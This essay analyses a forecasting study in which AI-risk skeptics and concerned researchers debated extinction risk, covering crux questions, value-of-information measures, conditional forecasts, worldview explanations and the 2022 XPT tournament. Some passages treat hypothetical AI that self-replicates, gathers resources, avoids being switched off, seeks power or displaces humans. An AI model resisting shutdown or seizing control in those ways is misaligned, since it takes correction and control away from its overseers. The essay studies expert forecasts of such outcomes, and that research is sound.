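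Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary but strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" is closer, because they judged the match themselves and never directly asked participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it had not. Most people on both sides were satisfied with the other group, but three of the eleven concerned participants and one of the skeptics were dissatisfied. The skeptics had heard the case for concern, but people can summarise an argument accurately without having taken it seriously, and the researchers accept that deeper understanding might take longer.

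### Which results by 2030 would change minds

The researchers used conditional forecasts to test whether the groups differed only because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they would agree once they knew what had happened by then. For each possible crux, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it did not happen from the other answers. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, the chance of the crux at 20%, and the chance of catastrophe given the crux at 6.2% must put the chance of catastrophe without the crux at 29.7%.

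The two groups' medians still differed under every answer. The gap in percentage points was smallest if experts chosen by the concerned group accepted a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. The concerned median would then fall to 2%, while the skeptic median would stay at 0.1%.

To compare cruxes, the researchers used a measure called value of information, or VOI. It is built on the log score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. VOI is the improvement in log score that a person can expect from learning the answer to the crux. If U is the catastrophe and C is the crux, the formula is:

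VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U given not C), P(U)]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much worse an old forecast q scores than a new forecast p if the new one is right:

KL[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance and the crux a 35% chance. This person would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 28% if the crux happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Using base-10 logarithms, the divergence from the original forecast is about 0.0080 if the crux happens and about 0.0027 if it does not. The average of the two, weighted by the 35% and 65% chances of those outcomes, is 0.0045.

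That number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the value of asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most any question could be worth to this person. For someone who puts the risk at 20%, the oracle is worth 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. Dividing also makes the groups comparable, because the oracle is worth only 0.0034 to someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly certain the catastrophe won't happen, but 0.244 to someone at 25%.

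| Event by 2030 | Median chance it happens (concerned / skeptics) | Median share of maximum VOI (concerned / skeptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 2.43% / 0% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% / 0% |
| Experts accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 1.51% / 0.01% |
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities in AI | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
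| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0% / 0.45% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

Apart from the question about dangerous capabilities, the events that mattered to one group mostly did not matter to the other. Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups, including questions about economic growth, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would divide Republicans from Democrats. Bad wording may explain some of the zeros. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, but a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it scored zero. Ume, a participant in the concerned group, thought such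 a demonstration would not be very difficult to produce.

Individual participants found some questions more useful than these medians suggest. If each participant could learn the answer only to the question most useful to them, the median concerned participant would get 5.3% of the oracle's value and the median skeptic 9.5%.

These figures are low partly because of arithmetic. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, since that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. The questions also cover events only up to 2030, while the risk estimates run to 2100. The researchers never asked how people would respond to several results at once, so they can say that no single question explains much of the gap, but not how much of it several surprising results together would explain.

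### Why one crux narrows the gap and another widens it

A result can matter a great deal to two people and leave them as far apart as before. The researchers therefore used a second measure, value of discrimination, or VOD, for the expected change in the disagreement between them. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is:

D = KL[a, b] + KL[b, a]

This adds what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other is right. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after the crux:

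VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

The weight w is an average of the two people's estimates of how likely the crux is. The researchers convert each estimate to odds, multiply the odds, take the square root, and convert the result back to a probability. A positive VOD means the pair should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

The best question for bringing people together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The question was the most useful one for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, counting its quick and in-depth versions together. The next best was the most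 useful for seven.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake and the concerned participant Yael, whose result was the median among all the pairs.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

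Blake's odds that evaluators will find the capabilities are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, which combine to a probability of 22.17%. Their disagreement, D, is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 if evaluators found the capabilities and fall to 0.401 if they did not, for a weighted average of 0.466. That average is 5.3% below the current D, which agrees with the published figure of 5.35% to within rounding.

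The researchers also state the result in percentage points, but their figure looks slightly wrong. They expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48, but weighting the two possible gaps gives 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7. Taking 5.35% off 22.7 gives the published number, so they seem to have applied a percentage from the logarithmic measure to a gap measured in points. The error makes little difference, because the crux reduces the expected gap by roughly one point either way.

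Blake's forecast hardly changes whatever evaluators find, so the size of the gap depends almost entirely on Yael's. The gap narrows only if evaluators don't find the capabilities. If they do, Yael becomes more worried and the gap grows to 30 points.

However, Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average, just as Dana cannot expect to become more worried. If we use Yael's own 31.5% probability that the capabilities will appear, Yael's forecasts under the two outcomes average 22.9%, and the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If we use Blake's 15% instead, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected narrowing therefore comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's opinion on whether the capabilities will appear.

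Learning the answer to the crux would reduce disagreement about catastrophe more for pairs who differ more on how likely the capabilities are. Riley, who puts catastrophe at 30%, gives the capabilities a 55% chance, while Flint, a skeptic who puts catastrophe at 1.1%, gives them a 1% chance. The compromise between them is 10%, far below Riley's estimate, and the researchers calculate that learning the answer would remove 23% of this pair's disagreement.

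For the groups as a whole, a negative answer would lower the concerned median from 25% to about 23%. A positive answer would raise the skeptic median tenfold, to 1%, while the concerned median would be 25%. The concerned median would then be 25 times the skeptic median, down from 250 times. The skeptics' change of mind would be large, but it has little effect on the average because the median skeptic gives a positive answer a 1% chance.

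The concerned participants disagreed about whether finding the capabilities would be bad news. Xander would raise the estimated risk by ten points because the finding would suggest shorter timelines. Zoe would be slightly less worried, because it would be encouraging if evaluators were good enough to expose such behaviour by 2030. Differences like this may explain why a few pairs of participants would, on average, disagree more once they knew whether the capabilities had been found.

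The question about alignment researchers asked whether at least three of five named researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The median pair for this question was Riley, who put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic who put it at one in a billion. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to 33.8% if they did not, while Claire's would stay the same in either case.

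Riley gives the researchers' change of mind a 20% chance and Claire gives it 1%, which combine to about 5%. Most of the weight therefore falls on the outcome in which the researchers stay worried and Riley becomes more so. By the researchers' measure, the pair's disagreement grows by 10.33%. (They convert this to 33.1 points, again by applying the percentage to the gap, while direct weighting gives 32.9.)

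In both examples, the skeptic thinks the event is less likely than the concerned participant does, so the compromise puts extra weight on the event not happening. The concerned participant is reassured if evaluators find no dangerous capabilities, and alarmed if no prominent researcher becomes less worried.

Most skeptics did not regard these five researchers as authorities. Seven of the nine who answered said it would make no difference to them if the researchers changed their minds. Gus explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their reasons for changing their minds would matter more than the change itself.

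### How far to trust conditional forecasts

All these calculations depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened. Rosenberg and colleagues list several reasons for doubt, starting with the lack of evidence that anyone can forecast technological change over such long periods. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. There is little evidence on conditional forecasts, and forecasters get no clear feedback on them.

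Spending longer on a question could reverse the direction in which forecasts moved. One crux was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe rose to 37% if this happened. When participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have reasoned that such disasters would provoke a serious response, but a median this unstable is a weak basis for ranking cruxes.

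The researchers dropped thirteen incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total. For example, someone who gives a crux a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 60% chance if the crux occurs, cannot consistently put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, because the first two figures imply at least 30%.

Some evidence also suggests that people mispredict their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates. Yet when they changed their estimates during the project, the reason they gave most often was greater attention from policymakers and the public. Perhaps they learn more from general attention than they would from any single law, but the researchers think the two facts seem inconsistent.

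The question about catastrophe could be read in two ways. Participants could estimate only the effect of a new AI regulation, or they could also consider what its existence would indicate about the world. A regulation might reduce the risk but also be a sign that AI had become frightening enough to regulate. Most participants seem to have used the second reading, so their answers are weak evidence of which policies they think would help.

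Two people may also imagine different events when they answer the same question. When the question is about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic pictures one that barely meets the technical criteria. They will seem to disagree about what the evidence means, even if they would react identically to the same incident. This is a particular problem for a shared-evidence test, because a conditional forecast describes the evidence in a sentence and each person must imagine the rest.

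Each group had only eleven people, so the researchers tested how much the rankings depended on chance. They repeatedly drew new groups of eleven from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above any given other question in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of many of the rest was mostly due to chance. Anyone can check the calculations with the code and forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository.

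### Different expectations beyond 2030

Longer-term expectations explain more of the gap between the groups, even though both expected "powerful AI" this century. The project defined this as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The median forecast of its chance of arriving by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned.

The researchers asked the concerned group and the skeptics when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Not all participants thought that such a change would be bad.

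Skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. An AI that can do 95% of cognitive tasks may still leave a "long tail" of important ones that need a person, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI would need physical abilities to control resources in the physical world, and these may lag behind its mental ones. Developers may also run short of useful training data. And people might build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, either because it costs too much or because they decide not to. The median skeptic gave this last outcome a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

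The disagreement shrank when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, caused either by AI itself or by its misuse. These included extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a world in which the typical person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
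| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups expect similar amounts of trouble but at different times.

That is partly true, but the groups expected different kinds of bad outcomes. The skeptics' medians for the separate outcomes before 2100 add up to about 7.6%, of which extinction makes up less than 0.1 percentage points. Most of the rest is for outcomes in which humanity survives but is miserable. For the concerned group, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the corresponding sum. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the median skeptic gave 0.02%. The survey did not separate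 the outcomes after 2100, so the skeptics' later figures may also consist mainly of outcomes that people would survive.

Participants disagreed about both how likely very fast economic growth was and what it would mean for AI risk. They forecast the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among skeptics, and the highest skeptic forecast was below the lowest concerned one. For the concerned group, this was the most informative question, worth nearly 9% of the maximum. If such growth occurred, ten participants would become more worried about existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Both groups were divided on this. Stella, a concerned participant, thought that growth on this scale would mean people had learned to control very capable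 systems. Others took it as a sign that dangerous systems were near.

Different expectations about timing therefore account for part of the gap in forecasts for 2100, but those expectations also need explaining. The skeptics expect powerful AI this century, yet they think humans will stay in charge for another three and a half centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues give a preliminary list of the skeptics' reasons and leave the explanation to future research.

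## Whether that project showed a disagreement deeper than AI

The last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the two groups had different worldviews. The groups might disagree about what kinds of evidence to trust, how to choose a reference class for an unusual event, or how political systems behave. The researchers reasoned that if the groups agreed about most developments in AI but still disagreed about the risk, a deeper difference might be the cause.

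The groups did not agree about most developments in AI. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them, while the median skeptic gave 10%. The figures were 20% and 5% for an AI with enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car. The groups' dates for AI displacing humans were also four centuries apart. Ordinary disagreement about AI could therefore account for much of the gap in risk estimates, and the case for a deeper difference rests mainly on the reasons participants gave. The researchers say a detailed analysis of worldview was beyond their project's scope, and they offer only observations.

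### Which claims are extraordinary

Both groups wanted extraordinary evidence for extraordinary claims, and each thought the other was making one. The skeptics' view can be put into numbers using humanity's survival for something like 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of extinction in the next century, or about 0.03%. The skeptics' median forecast for AI was not far from that, at 0.1%.

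A concerned participant can accept this calculation but deny that it applies, since none of those centuries contained a machine smarter than people. Wesley, from the concerned group, took roughly this position in a call with the skeptic Blake. Wesley did not think humanity was generally in danger, saying "it requires a really extraordinary thing for humanity to get knocked off track", but considered AI to be such a thing. On this evidence, Wesley largely shares the skeptics' view of ordinary centuries and disagrees with them about AI.

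Wesley then tried to find out whether Blake's confidence was about AI or about humanity, by asking Blake to imagine that aliens far cleverer than people appeared on Earth and wanted a different atmosphere. If Blake still expected humans to survive for a long time, the two of them disagreed about how hard humans are to kill. If Blake would be terrified, they only needed to discuss whether AI resembles the aliens. Blake first replied "I agree about that", which didn't make clear which was the case. This was a small cross-domain test, and the project would have learned a lot by asking all 22 people the same question.

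### Slow change and the fate of other species

The skeptics' belief that the world changes slowly seems to extend beyond AI. Ash, a skeptic, argued that for a new technology to be widely available in 2030, its consumer market should have started by 2023. By that standard, virtual reality might be widely available in 2030, but humanoid robots would not.

But the skeptics' median forecasts for some AI capabilities were higher than those of the concerned: 70% against 65% for coding, and 20% against 10% for solving novel mathematical problems. The skeptics also expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work this century. They expected adoption and robotics to be slow, along with any path from capable AI to human extinction.

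Blake's disagreement was about timing. Wesley had compared the situation to a car with a stuck accelerator and a driver who is still steering, for now. Blake would not have been surprised by a crash, but objected to predicting that it would happen between mile markers 1 and 1.1, and found it suspicious that the decisive period should coincide with the lifetimes of people now living. On another forecasting platform, Blake put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4%, twenty times the 0.2% Blake gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100. Pascal, a concerned participant, guessed that the concerned group thinks this century is unusually dangerous, while the skeptics expect similar risk in each of the next few centuries.

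Skepticism that one's own lifetime is special is a good candidate for a worldview. It applies to any prediction of a turning point, including those about religion, energy or population, and an investigator could ask people about it without mentioning AI.

The concerned group started from the fate of large mammals when humans arrived. This is also a reference class, and at least one member used it that way, lowering their forecast after better understanding how often non-human species died out once humans arose. Both groups consulted history but disagreed about which part of it resembles the arrival of AI, so they do not divide neatly into people who consult history and people who theorise.

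### Trust in long arguments

Some skeptics expressed a distrust of theory that seems older than their opinion of AI. Gus had followed the argument for instrumental convergence but doubted that the two sides could ever settle it, partly because discussing similar thought experiments at college had left Gus very wary of them. This is better evidence of a general belief than most of what participants said, because Gus traced the wariness to something other than AI. But it is still one person's account of their own past, given during an argument. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other group was about the length of the chain of events leading to extinction.

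Other skeptics engaged with the theory and criticized its content. Eve cited an essay by Andrei Plakhov, who works on AI at the Russian company Yandex, about the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips kills everyone to get more material. Plakhov objects that the AI would reason this way only if its goal were unlimited. Engineers use a technique called regularization, which makes simplicity part of what a system is trained to achieve. Plakhov expects a real factory's AI to have a goal such as making many paperclips quickly and within a budget, with diminishing rewards for extra ones. A quadrillion paperclips in a year would then score worse than a billion in six months, and the AI would gain nothing by killing everyone.

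Wesley answered with a paper and said its mathematical results show that many agents with limited goals also tend to seek power. Eve replied that the paper never mentions regularization, and that the behaviour it describes is a set of shortcuts that make a system perform badly. They argued for several days about what the results covered, and neither appealed to a general rule about how far to trust theory. Someone who asked only whether Eve accepts the multi-step argument for AI risk would record a "no" and might attribute it to worldview, but Eve's stated objection was to one premise about how engineers train AI.

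Pascal and the skeptic Flint also traced their disagreement to a question about AI. Flint thought extinction very unlikely because hunting down everyone would take an AI enormous effort. Pascal asked whether Flint's forecast would change if an AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint said it would. Pascal broadly accepted existing estimates of how hard it is to kill everyone, so the remaining question was how much power AI would control. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times larger, and Pascal thought it unlikely that an AI could then cause extinction with less than 0.1% of its resources. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times larger, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that an AI could.

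It is also unclear whether the concerned group's argument is long. Wesley considered the basic case simple, and anyone can state it in one sentence or divide it into ten premises. The researchers would have needed both groups to agree on how to count steps before concluding that one group trusts long arguments more.

### Default-success and default-failure

Teshi's distinction between default-success and default-failure reasoning is the project's clearest account of how people can reach opposite conclusions about the same situation. Someone reasoning in the default-success style might assume that disaster takes five steps, each with a 40% chance if the earlier ones have happened, and conclude that the chance of all five is about 1%.

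In the default-failure style, disaster happens unless certain conditions hold. Suppose there are five, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance that all five hold is about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster. The person who gets 67% is therefore optimistic about every condition, while the person who gets 1% thinks every step toward disaster is fairly likely.

The two calculations cannot both be complete, because the chances of disaster and survival must add up to 100%. The first leaves out every other route to disaster, and the second leaves out the possibility of recovering when a condition fails. Accounting for both brings the answers closer together.

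| How the estimate is built | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One route to disaster, with five steps at 40% | 1% |
| Ten independent routes like it | 10% |
| A hundred independent routes like it | 64% |
| Five conditions for survival at 80%, with no second chances | 67% |
| The same, but people repair half the failures | 41% |
| The same, but people repair nine failures in ten | 10% |

A person can therefore start in either style and reach 10% or 60%. The style matters most for someone who writes only one list.

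Whether a person's choice of style reflects a worldview depends on their reason for it. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence thinks that almost any goal could lead an AI to the same dangerous behaviour. On that view there are many routes to disaster, so a list of steps along one of them doesn't address most of the risk. This reason for the choice is a belief about AI. Whether people repair their failures seems a more general question, but the answer still depends partly on whether an AI would leave them time to do so.

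Teshi, who put the chance of extinction at around 60%, argued from something particular to AI, saying that people who build AI far more capable than themselves should expect to lose control of it by default. The call with Blake showed that Wesley assumed humanity would succeed in general and fail only with AI. On the other side, Flint argued that a complex chain of events is usually highly improbable if each step has to turn out about as badly as possible, and that argument applies to events of any kind. These are three people out of 22, but they suggest that a style of reasoning could be a general habit in one group and a conclusion about AI in the other. Asking everyone to estimate the chance of a nuclear war, and seeing which kind of list they wrote, would have helped to test this.

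### Trust in human response

Blake also thought the concerned group underestimated humanity's instinct for self-preservation. Two other skeptics, Hank and Kim, expected people to react as the threat grew. In the call with Wesley, Blake said the pace of technology was only a limited guide to the risk, because humans would decide the outcome through politics and regulation.

The concerned participants were more pessimistic, but often about something narrower. Teshi said the leading AI companies were reckless and had neglected straightforward safety measures. A person could agree with Blake about humanity and with Teshi about the companies. Yael came closer to a general claim by saying that coordination across civilisation looks hard.

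Three members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political and public reaction to AI, one of them by half. That person's doubts about human response could evidently change with events in AI policy. If the group's pessimism reflected a settled view of institutions, a few weeks of news should not have changed it much. These changes do not rule out a worldview, since people can revise those too, but they make a deep and stable one less likely.

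### Whose change of mind counts

The question about alignment researchers halving their estimates was worth 2.43% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and 0% to the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups disagree about what counts as good evidence.

The contrast between 2.43% and 0% exaggerates that difference, because the measure depends on where a person starts. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% and trusts the alignment researchers completely would halve their own estimate if the researchers halved theirs. Using the median skeptic's 3% chance of that happening, the question is worth only about 0.06% of the maximum to this person. For an equally trusting concerned participant, who starts at 25% and gives the event a 20% chance, it is worth about 2.1%. Most of the gap between 2.43% and 0% would therefore remain even if both groups trusted the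 researchers equally.

The corresponding question about superforecasters was whether their median estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.4% to at least 5%. That would be a thirteenfold increase in the odds, a much bigger surprise than the halving required by the question about alignment researchers. The questions are so different that comparing their scores doesn't show which kind of expert people trusted more.

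The skeptics' direct statements are more convincing. Most of those who answered said they would not have changed their forecasts at all if the alignment researchers had changed theirs. That shows a lack of trust, though perhaps only on this subject. A skeptic may think that people who chose to work on AI risk are bound to overestimate it, and still trust them about software or economics. Nobody asked the skeptics about their trust on other subjects.

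### Whether new facts would have changed their minds

The researchers' most direct argument for a deeper disagreement is that the groups talked for eight weeks but mostly kept their opinions. If the participants disagreed only about facts about AI, the researchers argue, learning new facts should have changed their minds, so their disagreement must extend beyond such facts.

This argument only works if the participants learned new facts, and Rosenberg and colleagues say in the same passage that discussions and online comments gave the participants little new evidence about what will happen with AI. With so little new evidence, people who disagreed only about AI would also have kept their opinions, so both explanations predict what the researchers saw.

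A gap that stays almost unchanged is stronger evidence of a deep difference in worldview if participants learned a lot about AI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gap would stay almost unchanged 95% of the time if the disagreement came from worldview, and 90% of the time if it was only about AI and participants learned little. Someone who began by giving the two explanations equal odds should move from 50% to 51% in favour of worldview after seeing that result. If participants had learned a lot, a disagreement only about AI might have left the gap almost unchanged just 30% of the time, and the same result would have raised the worldview explanation to 76%.

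Many of the disputed facts were also not yet known. Whether advanced AI systems tend to develop dangerous goals is a question about AI, but nobody could look up the answer in 2023, and two people can disagree about it for years without disagreeing about anything else. Some concerned participants did lower their forecasts in response to relevant news that arrived during the project, which was the political reaction to GPT-4.

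The conditional forecasts give a better version of the argument, because people made them while supposing that they had learned something, and the gap between the groups remained under every supposition. But each forecast was conditional on a single event, nearly always one by 2030, and the groups expected very different things from AI after 2030. The researchers did not calculate how much of the gap would remain between people who agreed about those later developments, so what they call worldview could include a lot of disagreement about the long-term future of AI.

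### What the design could not show

The project never measured anyone's worldview. The researchers noticed general themes in what participants had written and said about AI, and listed beliefs that "seem more common" in one group. They did not say how many people held each belief, except that three skeptics disagreed mainly about long chains of events. Nobody unaware of the participants' forecasts checked whether the themes separated the groups.

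Some of the quotations used to support claims about one group come from members of the other. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments for each position, and the researchers use these lists as evidence of what each group believes. The evidence that skeptics distrust theory includes remarks by Pascal, Stella and Xander, who were all in the concerned group and were describing their opponents' arguments. The evidence that the concerned group distrusts base rates includes remarks by Blake and Hank, who were skeptics. Such remarks show that people recognised the other side's arguments, but they are weak evidence that the other side applies those arguments outside AI.

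The project also asked no questions meant to compare the groups on subjects other than AI, though a few of the possible cruxes did not mention it.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% |
| US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% |
| Conflict between China and Taiwan | 30% | 25% |

The concerned group gave much higher odds to a great-power war and to unusually fast growth, which fits a general expectation that the world will change quickly. The two groups' forecasts on Taiwan were nearly the same. But these were ten-minute forecasts by small groups, and the participants knew the project was about AI. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy and unsettle the balance of power will give higher odds to both growth and war, whatever they think about change in general. The skeptics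 had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, which also covered nuclear and biological risks, so the researchers could have made a fairer comparison by asking the concerned group those questions too.

Recruitment causes a further problem, because the groups differed in many ways besides their views on AI risk. The skeptics were nearly all superforecasters, with long practice at using base rates. The concerned participants were researchers who already knew the subject, recruited through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The project's organizers chose them partly because they could present the case for concern clearly. If one group cites base rates and the other cites theory, this could reflect worldview, professional habit, or the way advocates of each position normally argue.

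A few participants could have helped separate these possibilities. Two skeptics were domain experts, and several concerned participants had strong public records on short-range forecasts. If the two experts reasoned like the superforecasters, training would be a less likely explanation, though two people would be too few to settle the question.

The preparation was also one-sided. The skeptics received a reading list on AI risk and could attend three question-and-answer sessions with experts. The concerned participants had no equivalent course on base rates or the history of failed predictions. The project therefore tested skeptics' responses to the theoretical case more thoroughly than concerned people's responses to the case against relying on theory.

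Personality may also help explain the disagreement. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often, and communicated a lot by email, which Rosenberg and colleagues think may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experience. The researchers did not test either idea.

Finally, forecasts varied widely within the groups. At the start, the highest skeptic forecast was 30 million times the lowest, while the concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' median. Forecasts as low as one in a billion are probably not precise, but an explanation that covers only the difference between the groups leaves most of this variation unexplained. Variation within a group could also help test an explanation. If distrust of theory lowers people's estimates, the most distrustful skeptics should have the lowest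 ones, and recruitment could not easily produce that pattern within a single group.

### Objections from readers

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum raised some of the same doubts. One asked whether the concerned group trusts multi-step arguments on other subjects or only about AI, and the institute could not answer. Its list of future research includes whether the difference would persist in other debates and whether trust in theory is related to forecasting accuracy.

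Another reader suggested that the concerned group argues this way only because it has to argue against precedent. If so, the two groups could have the same attitude to theory, and each would argue as the other does if they swapped positions. For example, a superforecaster who criticises a popular prediction of peace might also need a long argument.

A superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament thought this was probably right but didn't help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and this one had failed to persuade careful people who had spent many hours on it. They also wondered whether studying philosophy makes people harder to persuade, since the subject is full of plausible arguments that convince almost nobody but their authors. That fits what Gus said about college.

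A participant in the project objected that the researchers had chosen these superforecasters for their low estimates, so their continued doubt was unsurprising. One person also replied that their forecasting records were mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several participants concerned about AI risk had records as good or better. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics responded that their resistance was still informative, because deeper study could have exposed gaps in their thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. The superforecaster added that the wider group in 2022, who weren't chosen for their doubt, had not been persuaded either.

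These replies are mostly about who is right and do little to show why the groups disagree. People can reject an argument after many hours because they distrust such arguments in general or because they think one of its premises is false. The suggestion about precedent is more useful here because it can be tested. If the concerned group's style of argument comes from its position, its members should argue from base rates on subjects where they expect nothing unusual to happen.

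Another objection was that the project might have asked the wrong question. One reader thought its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers that the reader would call existential catastrophes. In the rest, AI takes control but the economy grows and a good number of people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute said it had wanted a broader definition but had struggled to find criteria that would settle whether such an outcome had occurred. It also pointed to the forecasts of AI killing more than 60% of people. On that question the concerned group's median is 32 times the skeptics' median, compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. The wording therefore affects the size of the gap, but the gap is large on both questions.

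### A project that could have tested the claim

A better test would begin before anyone discussed AI. Participants would answer questions about how fast past technologies spread and how close the Cold War came to disaster. They would also read several multi-step arguments, such as one that a new kind of loan will cause a banking crisis, and say how much each one changed their estimate. This might take two hours, compared with the 80 that the median skeptic spent on the project. The researchers would publish their predictions before the test, including which answers should go with a high estimate of AI risk.

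They would also recruit four groups instead of two: superforecasters who are worried about AI, superforecasters who are not, and safety researchers of both kinds. Everyone would receive the same preparation on both sides of the argument. The participants would then debate a second subject, chosen so that the people worried about AI would be defending precedent. If those people still preferred theory, their position on AI would not be the reason they argue that way.

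The most important comparison would be between worried and unworried people within each profession. If worried superforecasters and worried safety researchers are each more easily persuaded by the argument about loans than their unworried colleagues, the 2023 project was probably right about a difference that goes beyond AI. If superforecasters resist the argument and safety researchers accept it, regardless of how worried they are, the project found a difference between the two professions that was mistaken for a cause of their disagreement about AI.

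## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, the year before it had AI skeptics and people concerned about AI debate each other. The XPT was larger, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so the tournament is the closest thing so far to a cross-domain test of the dispute over AI.

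Participants first answered alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later, each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, debated again and resubmitted its forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

Forecasters cannot be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

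### The gap on AI beside the gaps on other risks

Extinction, for the tournament's purposes, meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. These are the median forecasts of extinction by 2100:

| Cause of extinction | Experts on that risk | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
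| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The pathogen forecasts come from a separate survey of the participants because the tournament's funders worried that a long discussion of engineered diseases might spread dangerous knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the gap between the groups in percentage points, and by that measure they were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But both groups gave higher estimates for AI than for nuclear war, which by itself widens the gap in points. Measured as a ratio, the disagreement about AI is about the same size as the one about nuclear war and much smaller than the one about pathogens.

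The two groups disagreed about every risk, including nuclear war, where they should have agreed if they differed only in their beliefs about AI. This suggests that something more general divides them, such as whether they believe the world is fragile.

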